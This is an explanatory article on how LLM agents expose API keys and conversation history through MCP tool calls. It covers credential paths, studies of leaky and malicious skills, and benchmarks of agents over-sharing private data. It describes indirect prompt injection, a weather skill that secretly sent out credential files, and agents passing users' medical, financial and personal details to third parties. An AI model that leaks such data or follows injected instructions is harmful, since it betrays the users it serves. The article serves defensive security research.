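# Exposure of secrets and conversation history in the tool calls of LLM agents

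## What does an agent send when it calls a tool?

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can call tools, for example to search the web, query a database or send an e-mail, and read the results before continuing. The model only writes the tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a search phrase or a recipient. Other software, which often belongs to another company, carries out the request. Every such call moves some data out of the application in which the user is typing.

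Some of that data should stay where it is. A secret, also called a credential here, is a value that grants access, such as a password, a token or an API key (a string that identifies a program to an online service). Many secrets are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so the service cannot tell the owner from a thief. The user's conversation with the agent usually doesn't grant access to anything, but it can contain a diagnosis, a salary or an unannounced product plan, none of which a tool for filing bug reports needs. Exfiltration is the transfer of data to a party that should not have it. An attacker may have arranged the transfer, or the model may have included more data than necessary in a tool call's argument.

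### Host, client and server

The host is the application that runs the model, holds the conversation and passes calls to tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is one example. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation.

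In the Model Context Protocol, the host creates a separate internal client for each server it connects to, and each client communicates only with its own server. The server offers the tools, and may be a small program on the user's computer or a service on someone else's. One of the protocol's design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the host, and each server gets only the context it needs. How far this holds in practice depends on the host because, according to its overview, the protocol leaves each application to decide how to use the model and manage its context.

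MCP is very widely used. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with somewhat over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but other figures also suggest wide use. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts 64,935 servers in the official registry on 15 November 2026, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls over MCP reached 98 times their January level by August. The best figure for the number of people using MCP comes from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), which reports that millions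 use the servers in Claude's directory every day.

### One call, from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to open an issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks, to report that refunded items still count towards invoice totals. The issue belongs in the private GitHub repository where the company keeps the project's code. Because the repository is private, GitHub will accept the issue only with an access token. GitHub's own MCP server provides the `issue_write` tool for this job (GitHub, 2026).

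Before the model can use that tool, the host must request a list of tools from the server. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that sets out the arguments and their types. The host puts these into the model's context, meaning all the text the model reads at one step, so part of the context comes from whoever wrote the tool. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a feature, now in public beta, that lets a server also supply Claude with skills, which are written guidance for longer pieces of work.

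When the developer's request arrives, the host sends the model its standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and any earlier tool results. The model responds with the name `issue_write` and a set of arguments. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits this structured request, and other code runs the operation. The model never receives that code, only the schema beforehand and the result afterwards.

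Before sending a call, the host can ask the user to approve it. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the client show the arguments before sending them to the server, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Hosts differ in whether they ask. In *MCP Tools*, an article for the software company Elastic, Beretta, Carlock and Pease complain that users now accept calls wholesale. With some tools, the host has no chance to ask. For example, Anthropic runs its web search tool on its own servers, where the model may search and read results several times before the developer's application gets a response.

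If the call goes ahead, the host sends something like this (slightly shortened):

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_write

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "issue_write",
   "arguments": {
     "method": "create",
     "owner": "example-co",
     "repo": "billing",
     "title": "Invoice total is wrong after a refund",
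     "body": "Refunded items still count towards the total."
   },
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "example-assistant", "version": "2.1"}
   }}}
```

The server uses the token to create the issue and returns a short text, perhaps the new issue's number. The host adds this text to the context and runs the model again. In Anthropic's version of the loop, the next request contains the original messages, the model's response and the tool result. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same practice, with the tool definitions also sent back to the model. The model then writes either another call or a final answer for the developer. Whatever it put into `body` stays in the context for the rest of the conversation unless the host trims it, and any later call can use it.

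### Three channels

Data travels in that request through three channels, which discussions of agent security often run together.

The model writes the arguments, which here are the repository's owner and name, the issue's title and body, and the instruction to create a new issue. The schema for `body` requires only a string, so the model can fill it with anything in the context, from one sentence about refunds to the developer's last forty messages. MCP's principle that the conversation history stays with the host gives no protection here, because the host forwards the whole argument, including any history the model has put in it.

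The host also attaches data to tool calls without involving the model. Every MCP request has a `_meta` field with the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities, which are fairly harmless. But a server may also respond to a call by requesting more input, such as the user's GitHub username. The host then shows the user a form and repeats the call with the answer attached. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in late November that Claude would soon be able to send PDFs, spreadsheets and images to MCP servers without passing them through the model's context (*Claude的MCP迎来升级*, 2026).

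The host supplies the authentication token separately from the tool's arguments. For GitHub's remote server, it can put the token in an `Authorization` header, a line sent before the body of a web request. For the local version, which runs on the developer's machine, the token goes into an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. `issue_write` has no argument for a token, and the model can open the issue without reading one. The token allows more than filing a bug report, because `issue_write` requires the same permission, called `repo`, that GitHub's server requires for opening pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and starting automated workflows.

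A value's position in the message does not show whether the model wrote it or the host added it. Glama's *create_issue* documents a GitHub tool from another developer. The tool's published schema has fields for the owner, the repository, the title and a few optional details, but none for a token, although the server's code takes a GitHub token from the arguments it receives. Since the schema omits that field, the host presumably adds the token after the model has finished writing. A log of the arguments on that server would contain the token even though the model never saw it.

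The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also lets a server mark an argument to be copied into a header, so that load balancers, proxies and firewalls can route the request without parsing the message. Because these intermediaries can see header values, the MCP specification warns server developers not to mark passwords, keys, tokens or personal data this way.

### Who can read the call

The refund issue has the following readers, assuming that the host and the model belong to different companies and the server is remote.

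| Part of the call | Model provider | Host | Tool operator | Logs | Later turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments the model writes (title, body) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the host or server logs calls in full | Yes |
| Data the host attaches (client name, form answers) | Only if the host also puts it into the context | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the host or server logs whole requests | Only if the host puts it into the context |
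| Access token in a header | No | Yes | Yes | Only if some component logs headers unmasked | No |
| Tool result (issue number) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the host or server logs results | Yes |

When one company runs both the host and the model, it often holds the token too, though the model still does not read it. If the agent uses GitHub's own remote server, the token goes back to GitHub, which issued it, but if it uses someone else's server, a third party receives the token.

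Under the previous edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), clients should log tool usage for audit purposes. Without a record, nobody can find out later what was sent, but the log may also hold a second copy of any secret in a tool call's arguments. That copy can outlive the conversation, and people who took no part in the conversation may be able to read it.

### One context for everything

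The model cannot leak a token that stays in the header, because the token is not in its context. If a user pastes the token into the chat or the agent reads it in a file, it enters the context, and the model can copy it into a tool call like any other text.

A language model processes its instructions, the conversation and tool results together as one sequence. Conventional software can keep different kinds of text apart. For example, a well-written program passes a command and a customer's name to a database separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Hosts label the parts of the model's input so that it can tell the user's words from a tool's output, and developers train models to respect the labels and to be careful with strings that look like passwords. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and training only makes the right behaviour more likely. Nothing inside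 the model reliably prevents it from copying a secret into a tool call's arguments or following an instruction hidden in a document.

Beretta and colleagues point out that models attend to the meaning of parameter names, so a name suggesting that background information is welcome may be enough for a model to fill the field with files, system details or chat history, even without an explicit instruction.

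Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It is direct when the person typing to the model supplies the text, and indirect when the text reaches the model through material it reads while working, such as a web page, an e-mail, a tool result or a tool description. Suppose the assistant searches the existing issues for duplicates before it opens the new one. The text of those issues enters the context, so anyone who can file an issue in that repository can therefore write part of what the model reads. Beretta and colleagues note that OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks prompt injection first in its list of security risks for LLM applications.

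None of this is specific to MCP. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in April 2025 that the same vulnerabilities exist whenever someone gives tools to a model that may read untrusted text. Function calling and ChatGPT's plugins predate the protocol, and Beretta and colleagues write that many of the weaknesses they describe also apply to tools that don't use it.

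## How do API keys get into the model's context and into tool arguments?

The GitHub token in the refund example stays in a header, outside the model's context. Other keys enter the context when a user pastes them into the chat, a developer writes them into the agent's instructions, or a program the agent runs prints them in its output. The model can then copy them into any tool argument.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi et al., 2026) divides the exposure of a credential into five stages. In the first, introduction, a reusable secret enters a user message, a prompt template, a source file, a notebook, a tool definition or the configuration of an MCP server. In the second, propagation, the systems around the model copy it. The remaining stages cover the attack and the misuse of the key. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a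 credential vault for agents, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But their first two stages match what other researchers have found on real machines.

### Keys in the conversation

The simplest route is for a user to paste the key into the chat. Suppose nobody has set up a token for the refund issue. The agent reports an authentication error, the developer creates a token on GitHub's website and pastes it into the chat, and the agent tries again.

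The usual alternative to an API key is OAuth, a standard under which the user logs in through a browser and the service gives the application a token, ideally one that expires soon and permits only a few actions. MCP added support for OAuth 2.1 in March 2025. But many services that people want to connect to a model don't offer OAuth, according to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, an April 2025 article by the security company Trail of Bits. The MCP servers for those services need a long-lived API key, which the user has to supply somehow.

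Some developers have designed their tools around users pasting secrets into the chat. Superargs, a wrapper made by Supercorp, lets a user type into the chat the settings that an MCP server would normally receive when it starts, and the model passes them on. A community-made server for the design program Figma has a tool for setting the user's API token. Tools designed this way work in any host, and the user doesn't have to find a configuration file or restart anything. But unless another component swaps in the real value later, the model can only fill in a token argument if the token is in its context.

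Developers also put keys in the agent's standing instructions (the system prompt), so the model receives the key at every step. They are most tempted to do this when the agent has a general-purpose tool, such as one that runs shell commands or sends any web request, because the model then writes the entire request, including its authentication. A key written into a tool's schema, for instance as an argument's default value, is also sent at every step, so the model has it before the user types anything. Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets* points out that the developer sees no error or log entry when this happens.

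The main libraries for building agents don't require API keys to pass through the model's context or tool arguments. LangChain turns the parameters of a developer's Python function into the tool schema that the model reads. LangChain's *Tools* describes one exception, a parameter called `runtime`, which the library leaves out of the schema and fills in when the tool runs. The tool can use it to look up who the user is or fetch that user's token without involving the model. OpenAI's Agents SDK has a similar object for data that tools need, and OpenAI's *Context management* states that the library does not send it to the model. DataRobot, which sells AI software to businesses, has a tool library that takes credentials from request headers by default. It can instead read them from the server's environment, but DataRobot's *Tool authentication (drtools)* warns against this setting for shared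 deployments because every caller would act with the same tokens.

These three libraries therefore don't pass secrets through tool arguments by default, contrary to a common complaint about agent frameworks, but developers can still make them do it. LangChain reserves only two parameter names, `config` and `runtime`, so if a developer declares an ordinary parameter called `api_key`, the model has to supply the key. The hidden parameter also protects the secret only on its way into the tool. LangChain passes the tool's return value to the model as text, so if that text contains the secret, the model receives it.

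### One pasted key, several copies

Once the developer has pasted the GitHub token, it spreads even without an attack. The places in this table come from Kenney and colleagues and are applied here to the refund example.

| Where a copy ends up | How the token gets there |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | The host saves the message, and sends it to the model provider again with each later step |
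| Execution logs | The host or the server records the tool call with its arguments |
| Memory and vector stores (databases that find saved text by its meaning) | The host keeps an excerpt of the conversation for later sessions |
| Generated code | The model writes a script that calls GitHub, with the token in it, and the developer commits the script |
| Error messages | A call fails, and the server's reply repeats the request, token included |

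Most of these systems are built to store and retrieve text, so the copies last. Deleting the chat message removes at most one of them. The reliable remedy is to revoke the token at GitHub, which makes every copy useless, but the developer has to realise that this is necessary. To the developer, the session looks like a success because the token solved the agent's problem and the issue is open.

Kenney and colleagues' list of copies is a threat model, and they did not measure how often each kind of copy occurs. Evidence for individual kinds comes from people who looked at the files.

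### Plaintext files

Trail of Bits reported in April 2025 that Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in agents, saved their conversation logs with permissions that let any account on the computer read them. A key that a user had pasted into the chat was also in those logs, in a folder whose location anyone could look up.

Keys kept out of the chat were often no safer. Most MCP servers took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which the host often read from a configuration file. Trail of Bits found this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, kept its configuration file in the user's home directory. On macOS, the file's permissions let every account read it, including any plaintext API keys.

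The Figma server had both problems. The user supplied the token through a tool call, so it passed through the conversation. The server then saved it to a file in the home directory, using a standard function whose default permissions let other accounts read the file and, on some machines, write to it. An attacker with write access could replace the stored token with their own, causing the user to save confidential designs to the attacker's Figma account.

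Stricter file permissions offer limited protection, because a file that only its owner can read is still open to every program the owner runs, including malware and the agent itself. Trail of Bits also mentions flaws in unrelated software that expose files, and backup programs that copy configuration files to the cloud. It recommends that services offer OAuth, and that developers otherwise use the encrypted credential stores built into macOS and Windows, which it considers far preferable even to an owner-only plaintext file.

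Those findings describe particular versions of fast-changing software, and some hosts, including OpenAI's programming agent Codex, now offer what Trail of Bits asked for. The Codex *Configuration Reference* lists settings that store Codex's login and its OAuth credentials for MCP servers in the operating system's keyring instead of a file. Another setting stops Codex from saving session transcripts.

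Developers can still easily store keys in plaintext. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains how to set variables for Claude Code in a settings file, and one such file applies to everyone working on a project and is committed to source control with the code. The page's examples are timeouts, but the variables it documents include `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY`. A developer who puts that key in the shared file exposes it to everyone who can read the repository.

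Conversation logs can also collect keys that the user never typed. Many projects keep their settings in a `.env` file, a plaintext list of names and values that the program loads when it starts. *Claude Code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) says this method is appealing because it is simple, it works, and experienced developers have a standard exclusion list that keeps the file out of source control. That list doesn't stop an agent working in the folder from opening the file. Many smaller services have no test mode with less powerful keys, so the developer's own machine holds the production key. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) cites research by the security company Netwrix reporting that Claude Code saves the contents of files it reads, including `.env` files, in plaintext session records in the user's home directory.

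The largest count of keys in MCP configuration files comes from GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting exposed secrets and so benefits from alarming numbers. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), GitGuardian reports finding 24,008 unique secrets in these files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Google API keys were the most common valid secrets at 19.2%, followed by PostgreSQL connection strings at 14%. Most of the rest of the top five were keys for web search and web scraping services, the kind of services people connect to agents.

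Writing about the previous year's edition, Kenney and colleagues caution that totals like these depend on what the detectors cover and what counts as a secret. The figure of 2,117 valid credentials is therefore firmer than the 24,008. Both figures leave out private code, and GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written directly into the files, known as hardcoded secrets.

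GitGuardian puts much of the blame on documentation, since popular setup guides for MCP servers often tell users to put the key directly in a configuration file or on the command line. A developer who follows such a guide is handling the key the way the people who wrote the server recommend. Trend Micro, which also sells security products, reports in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* that its researchers found the same bad habits in MCP configuration files that they had earlier found in software development pipelines generally.

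### Environment variables and ambient authority

Most programs pass their environment variables to every program they start. If a developer sets a database password in a terminal and then launches an agent there, the agent receives the password. Each command and local tool server that the agent launches also receives it, unless something filters it out. Docker's *Credentials* warns that these variables are plaintext and visible to the user's other processes. Developers accept this because command-line programs already look for their credentials in the environment, so an agent started in a terminal that is already set up can push code or query the database without further setup.

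An installed component gets all the rights of the process that runs it, without anyone having to grant it a particular credential. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this ambient authority, a term from access control research. For example, a weather tool can read the database password as easily as the database tool can.

Programming agents that run on the user's own computer inherit much of the user's access by default. Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses a shell command can reach, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it is off by default. Even with the sandbox on, commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. Local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The user can name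 files and variables for the sandbox to withhold, have it show commands a placeholder instead of the real value, or use a separate setting that strips credentials from every program Claude Code starts. For deployments that need high security, Anthropic's *Secure deployment* suggests keeping credentials outside the boundary the agent runs in.

Codex filters environment variables by name. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, writes that by default it starts with the full environment and then removes any variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes the same filter without stating whether it is on by default, and advises users to start with an empty or minimal environment and add what the task needs. Filtering by name misses `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password, and `PGPASSWORD`, which holds one. It also removes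 keys that some tools need, which gives users a reason to switch it off.

Codex's shell snapshots could also expose keys that its filter would have withheld from commands. At the start of a session, Codex saves a snapshot of the user's shell so that later commands run with the same shortcuts and settings. According to Vaughan, the snapshot left out only two variables, the names of the current and previous folders, and saved the rest in a plaintext file. Any command or MCP server running under the user's account could then read the keys there. Two reports on Codex's GitHub page described the problem in July 2026, the second with a proposed patch, but OpenAI had not merged a fix when Vaughan wrote on 20 July. Vaughan attributes the problem to separate designs for the snapshots and the filter, which never shared a list of what to exclude.

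According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the hosted version of Codex, by contrast, makes secrets available only while the environment is being prepared and removes them before the agent starts work. This works for a key needed only to download a private software package, but not for the refund issue, where the agent needs access to GitHub during the task.

The evidence that frameworks expose secrets is thus much stronger for local programming agents than for LangChain or the Agents SDK, though the exposure occurs through the environment and the file system rather than through tool arguments. An environment variable that a tool inherits is not automatically in the model's context, but one line of code in the tool can put it there.

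### Program output

Programmers often print a value to check that their code works, then forget to delete the line. In ordinary software, the output goes to a terminal or a log, where few people look at it. An agent framework captures the output and gives it to the model as the tool's result. If the value was an access token, it enters the context and spreads from there as a pasted key does.

Chen and colleagues ran the largest study so far of how skills leak credentials and found that this was the most common flaw. A skill usually contains scripts for the model to run, as well as written instructions. In many frameworks, these scripts run directly on the user's computer, with all the access already available there.

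The study began with SkillsMP, an online marketplace that listed 170,226 skills on 12 February 2026. Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 17,022, or one in ten, and narrowed it down in steps:

1. A search for terms associated with credentials, in both the instructions and the code, excluded 8,343 skills with no matches.
2. A closer static analysis, which examines a program without running it, kept a skill if its code passed a credential to a function that sends data over the network, writes a log or saves a file. It also kept skills whose instructions mentioned a credential close to a verb such as "send" or "store", or contained typical phrases of prompt injection or deception. This left 3,156 candidates.
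3. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. Each fake carried a marker unique to that skill, so that they could trace any leak. They ran every skill three times on its advertised task, and three times with a hostile instruction planted in material that the skill would read. A skill went forward if it leaked in at least two of the ordinary runs or at least one of the hostile ones, and 1,427 did.
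4. Three of the researchers compared what each remaining skill was supposed to do with what it had done. They cleared 907 skills, mostly because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the job.

That left 520 skills with 1,708 distinct issues. Chen and colleagues attributed the issues in 437 skills to negligence and judged the other 83 skills malicious. The 520 skills are 3.1% of the sample, which would mean roughly 5,200 affected skills in the whole marketplace. The true number may well be higher, because the static analysis covers only Python and JavaScript code and cannot trace a secret after the program copies it into another variable. Chen and colleagues also studied only one marketplace, SkillsMP, and tested only one host, Claude Code.

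The 437 negligent skills had 1,371 issues between them:

| Flaw | Issues | Share of the 1,371 | Skills affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing or logging a credential | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Writing a credential into the code or documentation | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Passing a credential insecurely, for example on the command line | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Leaving a credential in temporary files, caches or command history | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

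Printed and logged credentials account for 73.5% of the issues that came from negligence and 59% of all 1,708 issues, though the paper at one point gives 73.5% as the share of all issues. One of the affected skills, for Google Workspace, printed both the access token and the refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Anyone able to put questions to the agent could then ask it for both tokens.

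It is less clear how often such skills leak in everyday use. Chen and colleagues state that 466 of the 520 expose credentials during normal execution. But by their classification, 237 of the negligent skills met the threshold for a leak only when the researchers had planted a hostile instruction. So at most 283 of the 520 (54%) leaked reliably without an attack. This difference matters when deciding whether to worry about bugs or attackers.

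In 72% of the cases where a developer had written a credential into a skill, the project's history mentioned an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that such assistants spread insecure habits. They may be right, but they give no comparable figure for skills without the flaw, and by early 2026 AI assistants had probably helped write a large share of all skills.

The malicious skills were rarer, about one in 200 of the sample. One advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an address the attacker controlled. Such mismatches between description and code help explain why Chen and colleagues had to read the instructions and code together to identify 397 of the 520 affected skills. By their count, a conventional scanner that looks only at code could have found 107.

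SkillsMP has removed all 83 malicious skills. For the negligent skills, the paper gives two figures that don't quite agree. One is that developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with a credential in the code, and the other is that they removed the credentials from all 107 affected repositories. But other people had already copied many of those projects, and deleting a credential from the original doesn't delete it from these copies, known as forks. Chen and colleagues found deleted credentials in more than 50 forks, where anyone could still use a key that its developer hadn't revoked.

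## Why do tools receive more of the conversation than they need?

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture*, part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, keeps the rule that a server should not read the whole conversation. Even if a host follows this rule fully, a server can still receive much of the conversation, because the model may copy any of it into a tool call's arguments.

Suppose the developer in the refund example complained earlier in the chat about a named customer who is threatening to sue over the wrong invoice. The model may include the customer's name and the threat in `body` because they make the bug report more convincing. Everyone with access to the repository can then read them. The specification doesn't define which context a bug report needs, and it could hardly do so for every tool. Unless the user reads the arguments before approving the call, nobody compares them with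 what the tool needs.

Over-sharing is the inclusion in a tool call of data that neither the user's intent nor the task requires. It can happen with honest tools and no attacker. (An attacker can also design a tool to collect the conversation, as a later section describes.)

### Open fields and whole records

Text fields as open as `body` are common. *ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) cites Shayesteh and Wilson, who examined 2,344 specifications of the outside services that custom versions of ChatGPT can call. Of these, 36.9% had at least one loosely constrained text field, with a name such as `query`, `notes` or `context`. Many tools need such a field because tasks like filing a bug report require free text. But a call full of personal details still matches the schema and usually completes the task, so neither the host nor the server reports an error.

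*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) describes a user who asks for the weather forecast near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent fills in the weather tool's location with the hospital's full name and street address, when the city would have been enough. The weather company can then guess that the user has cancer. A filter that searches for card numbers and e-mail addresses would not flag the hospital's name or address.

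Developers also tend to write retrieval tools that return a whole file or record, so that one tool can serve many requests. The whole result enters the context, and the model has to pick out the part that the next tool needs. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies these broad results as one of two main causes of over-sharing. The other is that models often fail to judge what to hold back during a complex task, even when they can recognise each item as sensitive.

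### A definition of over-exposed data

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who asks an agent to extract the payment date from a transaction record and e-mail it to an auditor. The agent calls a file-reading tool, which returns the whole record. It then calls an e-mail tool, and the model copies the record, including the card number and security code (CVV), into the e-mail.

Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as

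$$D_{OE} = (D_{trans} \setminus (D_{nec} \cup D_{int})) \cap D_{total}$$

An agent has over-exposed data if any data that a tool fetched reaches the recipient even though the user did not ask to send it and the task did not require it.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the auditor example |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{total}$ | Everything the first tool returned | Payment date, amount, card number, CVV |
| $D_{int}$ | Data the user explicitly asked to send | Payment date |
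| $D_{nec}$ | Data the user did not mention but the task cannot do without | None |
| $D_{trans}$ | Data from the first tool that reached the recipient | Payment date, amount, card number, CVV |
| $D_{OE}$ | Over-exposed data | Amount, card number, CVV |

In another version of the paper's example, the user also asks for the amount. The record and the e-mail are the same, but now only the card number and the CVV are over-exposed. A fixed list of sensitive fields therefore can't determine what is over-exposed, because that depends on the request.

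Most arguments about a particular case will be about what belongs in $D_{nec}$. An invoice number would belong there if the auditor could not identify the payment without it. Lin and colleagues apply a strict test, under which even a relevant field is necessary only if the agent could not fulfill the request without it.

The definition covers only over-sharing with third parties, so it excludes transfers between two components that both work for the user. It also covers only data that a tool fetched, so $D_{OE}$ would not include a diagnosis that the user had mentioned in the chat and the model had added to the auditor's e-mail. Measurements based on the formula therefore leave out the part of the problem that MCP's rule on conversation history addresses.

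### Five agents on one model

Lin and colleagues used this definition to test five agents: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes. Each agent had its own system prompt and rules for using tools, but all five ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the same simulated tools.

The researchers first identified which tools return results that another tool could take as arguments. This gave them 474 paths from a tool that fetches the user's data to one that sends data to a third party. For each path they generated five requests, fixing in advance which fields the user wanted to send. Three language models then voted on whether the task needed each extra field that the agent had sent.

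Testing five agents on 474 paths each gave 2,370 tests. In 2,337 of them, the agent followed the intended path for at least one of the five requests, and in 759 of those (32.48%) it over-exposed data at least once. The rate across individual runs was 26.31%. When an agent over-exposed data, it usually sent most of a record. In those runs, 12,219 of the 15,356 fields sent (79.57%) were unneeded. Some of the unneeded fields held authentication data and other secrets, so over-sharing can also leak credentials.

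The agents differed considerably, as these shares of runs with over-exposed data show:

| Agent | All runs | Software development | Social platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11.67% | 2.22% | 27.80% |
| Hermes | 23.43% | 16.44% | 28.28% |
| OpenClaw | 30.62% | 21.53% | 65.12% |
| Gemini CLI | 32.18% | 24.06% | 41.09% |
| Codex | 33.60% | 29.86% | 46.45% |

The model was the same throughout, so the differences must come mainly from the software around it. Lin and colleagues suggest that it matters how much of a tool's result an agent keeps, summarises or forwards, but they did not test these choices separately. The table is a poor guide for choosing a product, because Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI normally run on their own makers' models.

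The researchers wrote every request to lead from private data to an outside recipient, which many ordinary tasks never do, so the figure of 32.48% does not mean that a third of everyday tasks expose data. The automatic detection also makes some mistakes. Human reviewers confirmed 295 of the 319 affected paths (92.48%) it reported in four agents that the researchers had built themselves. At the same error rate, about 700 of the 759 cases would be correct.

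### Training for helpfulness

Open fields and whole records make over-sharing possible, but the model still chooses what to write. Li and Xu believe that training for helpfulness pushes a model to include all the context it has.

Before building software that rewrites tool calls, they measured how often models over-share. They wrote 20 everyday requests that contained personal information, such as asking for the weather near a doctor's office or e-mailing a manager to ask for a day off, and marked which details each tool needed. They gave the requests to three models, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with explicit instructions, including examples, to minimise private data. This table gives the share of tool calls with at least one unnecessary private detail.

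| Model | Ordinary prompt | Privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 76.2% |

All three models disclosed "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs" to the manager. One sent an accountant the user's income and social security number. Every model over-shared in half of the 20 scenarios. In five scenarios, including searches about addiction, custody and bankruptcy, no prompt stopped the over-sharing.

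Each percentage is based on only 20 requests, all chosen because they contained private details, and Li and Xu acknowledge in a related evaluation that rates in general use would be lower. Some of their judgements about what a tool needs are also debatable. They count it as over-sharing when a model titles a calendar entry "Couples Counseling with Dr. Patricia Hoffman" instead of "Appointment". That title reveals something sensitive to the calendar company, but many users would want to see which appointment it is.

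The explanation is plausible but unproven, because all three models had been trained to be helpful and the study included no model without that training for comparison. The effect of the privacy instructions does show that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could often leave details out but did not do so by default.

### Newer models

Li and Xu's study, published in August 2026, used three models from 2024. Fu and Fu, writing in November 2026, tested four much newer ones: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. Their 120 invented tasks cover travel, shopping and healthcare. For each task, they labelled which values the agent could send without asking, which it should confirm with the user first, and which it should withhold.

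Without any protection, the models completed 96% of the tasks but sent about four in five of the values they should have confirmed or withheld. Li and Xu counted calls, not values, so the two results can't show whether models have improved. The standard is also strict. A hotel booking that includes a phone number from the user's profile may count as a violation only because the agent didn't ask.

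Privacy instructions affected these models much more than the older ones, cutting the share of wrongly sent values to between 0 and 8%, depending on the model and the kind of task. But on the ordinary tasks, average success fell from 97% to about 75%, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash it fell to 55%. The models apparently became so cautious that they also left out values the tools needed.

Fu and Fu repeated the test without privacy instructions on 26 scenarios built around the schemas of real MCP servers, including GitHub's and that of the online shop platform Shopify. In 24 of them, the unprotected agent sent at least one value it shouldn't have.

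*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents built on current models, including the strongest families. The agents used MCP tools in 11 simulated applications, such as Gmail and Google Docs. In one of the 936 tasks, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate. An agent running GPT-6 Astra found a background check among the candidate's documents and passed details of it to the hiring manager, who did not need them.

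The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. Running each task five times instead of once raised the rates by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a single clean run is weak evidence that an agent is safe. The same model's leak rate could differ by more than 10 points between frameworks, and Lin and colleagues also found that the surrounding software mattered.

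These rates are high partly because Guo and colleagues wrote the tasks to provoke leaks. They never asked for protected information outright, but they used requests that tend to lead the agent to reveal it, such as asking it to make a briefing self-contained. People make such requests at work, though not every time.

On average, the agents leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. Models seem to have learned that certain strings are secret, but they are much worse at noticing that an ordinary fact is going to the wrong person, which is the usual problem when a tool call contains part of a conversation.

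### Web agents and longer texts

Some agents use websites as a person would, by clicking and typing, and each of those actions is also a tool call. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on private copies of a shopping site, Reddit and GitLab, which hosts software projects. Each of the 246 tasks came with a chat, an e-mail thread or a note, only part of which was relevant. One note combined thoughts about Zen Buddhism with an idea for a feature, and the agent had to file the feature as an issue on GitLab. The issue should not have mentioned that the user had left Christianity.

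The share of tasks with a leak ranged from about 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for GPT-4o mini. A system prompt that explained what counted as sensitive, with worked examples, reduced the range to between 6 and 18% and lowered task success by at most six percentage points. However, the agents completed fewer than half of the tasks even without this prompt, and an agent that gives up before writing anything can't leak anything. Leak rates may be higher for agents that finish their work.

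The type of task made a large difference. For the following counts, a task is included if at least one of the models leaked.

| Task | Ordinary prompt | Privacy prompt |
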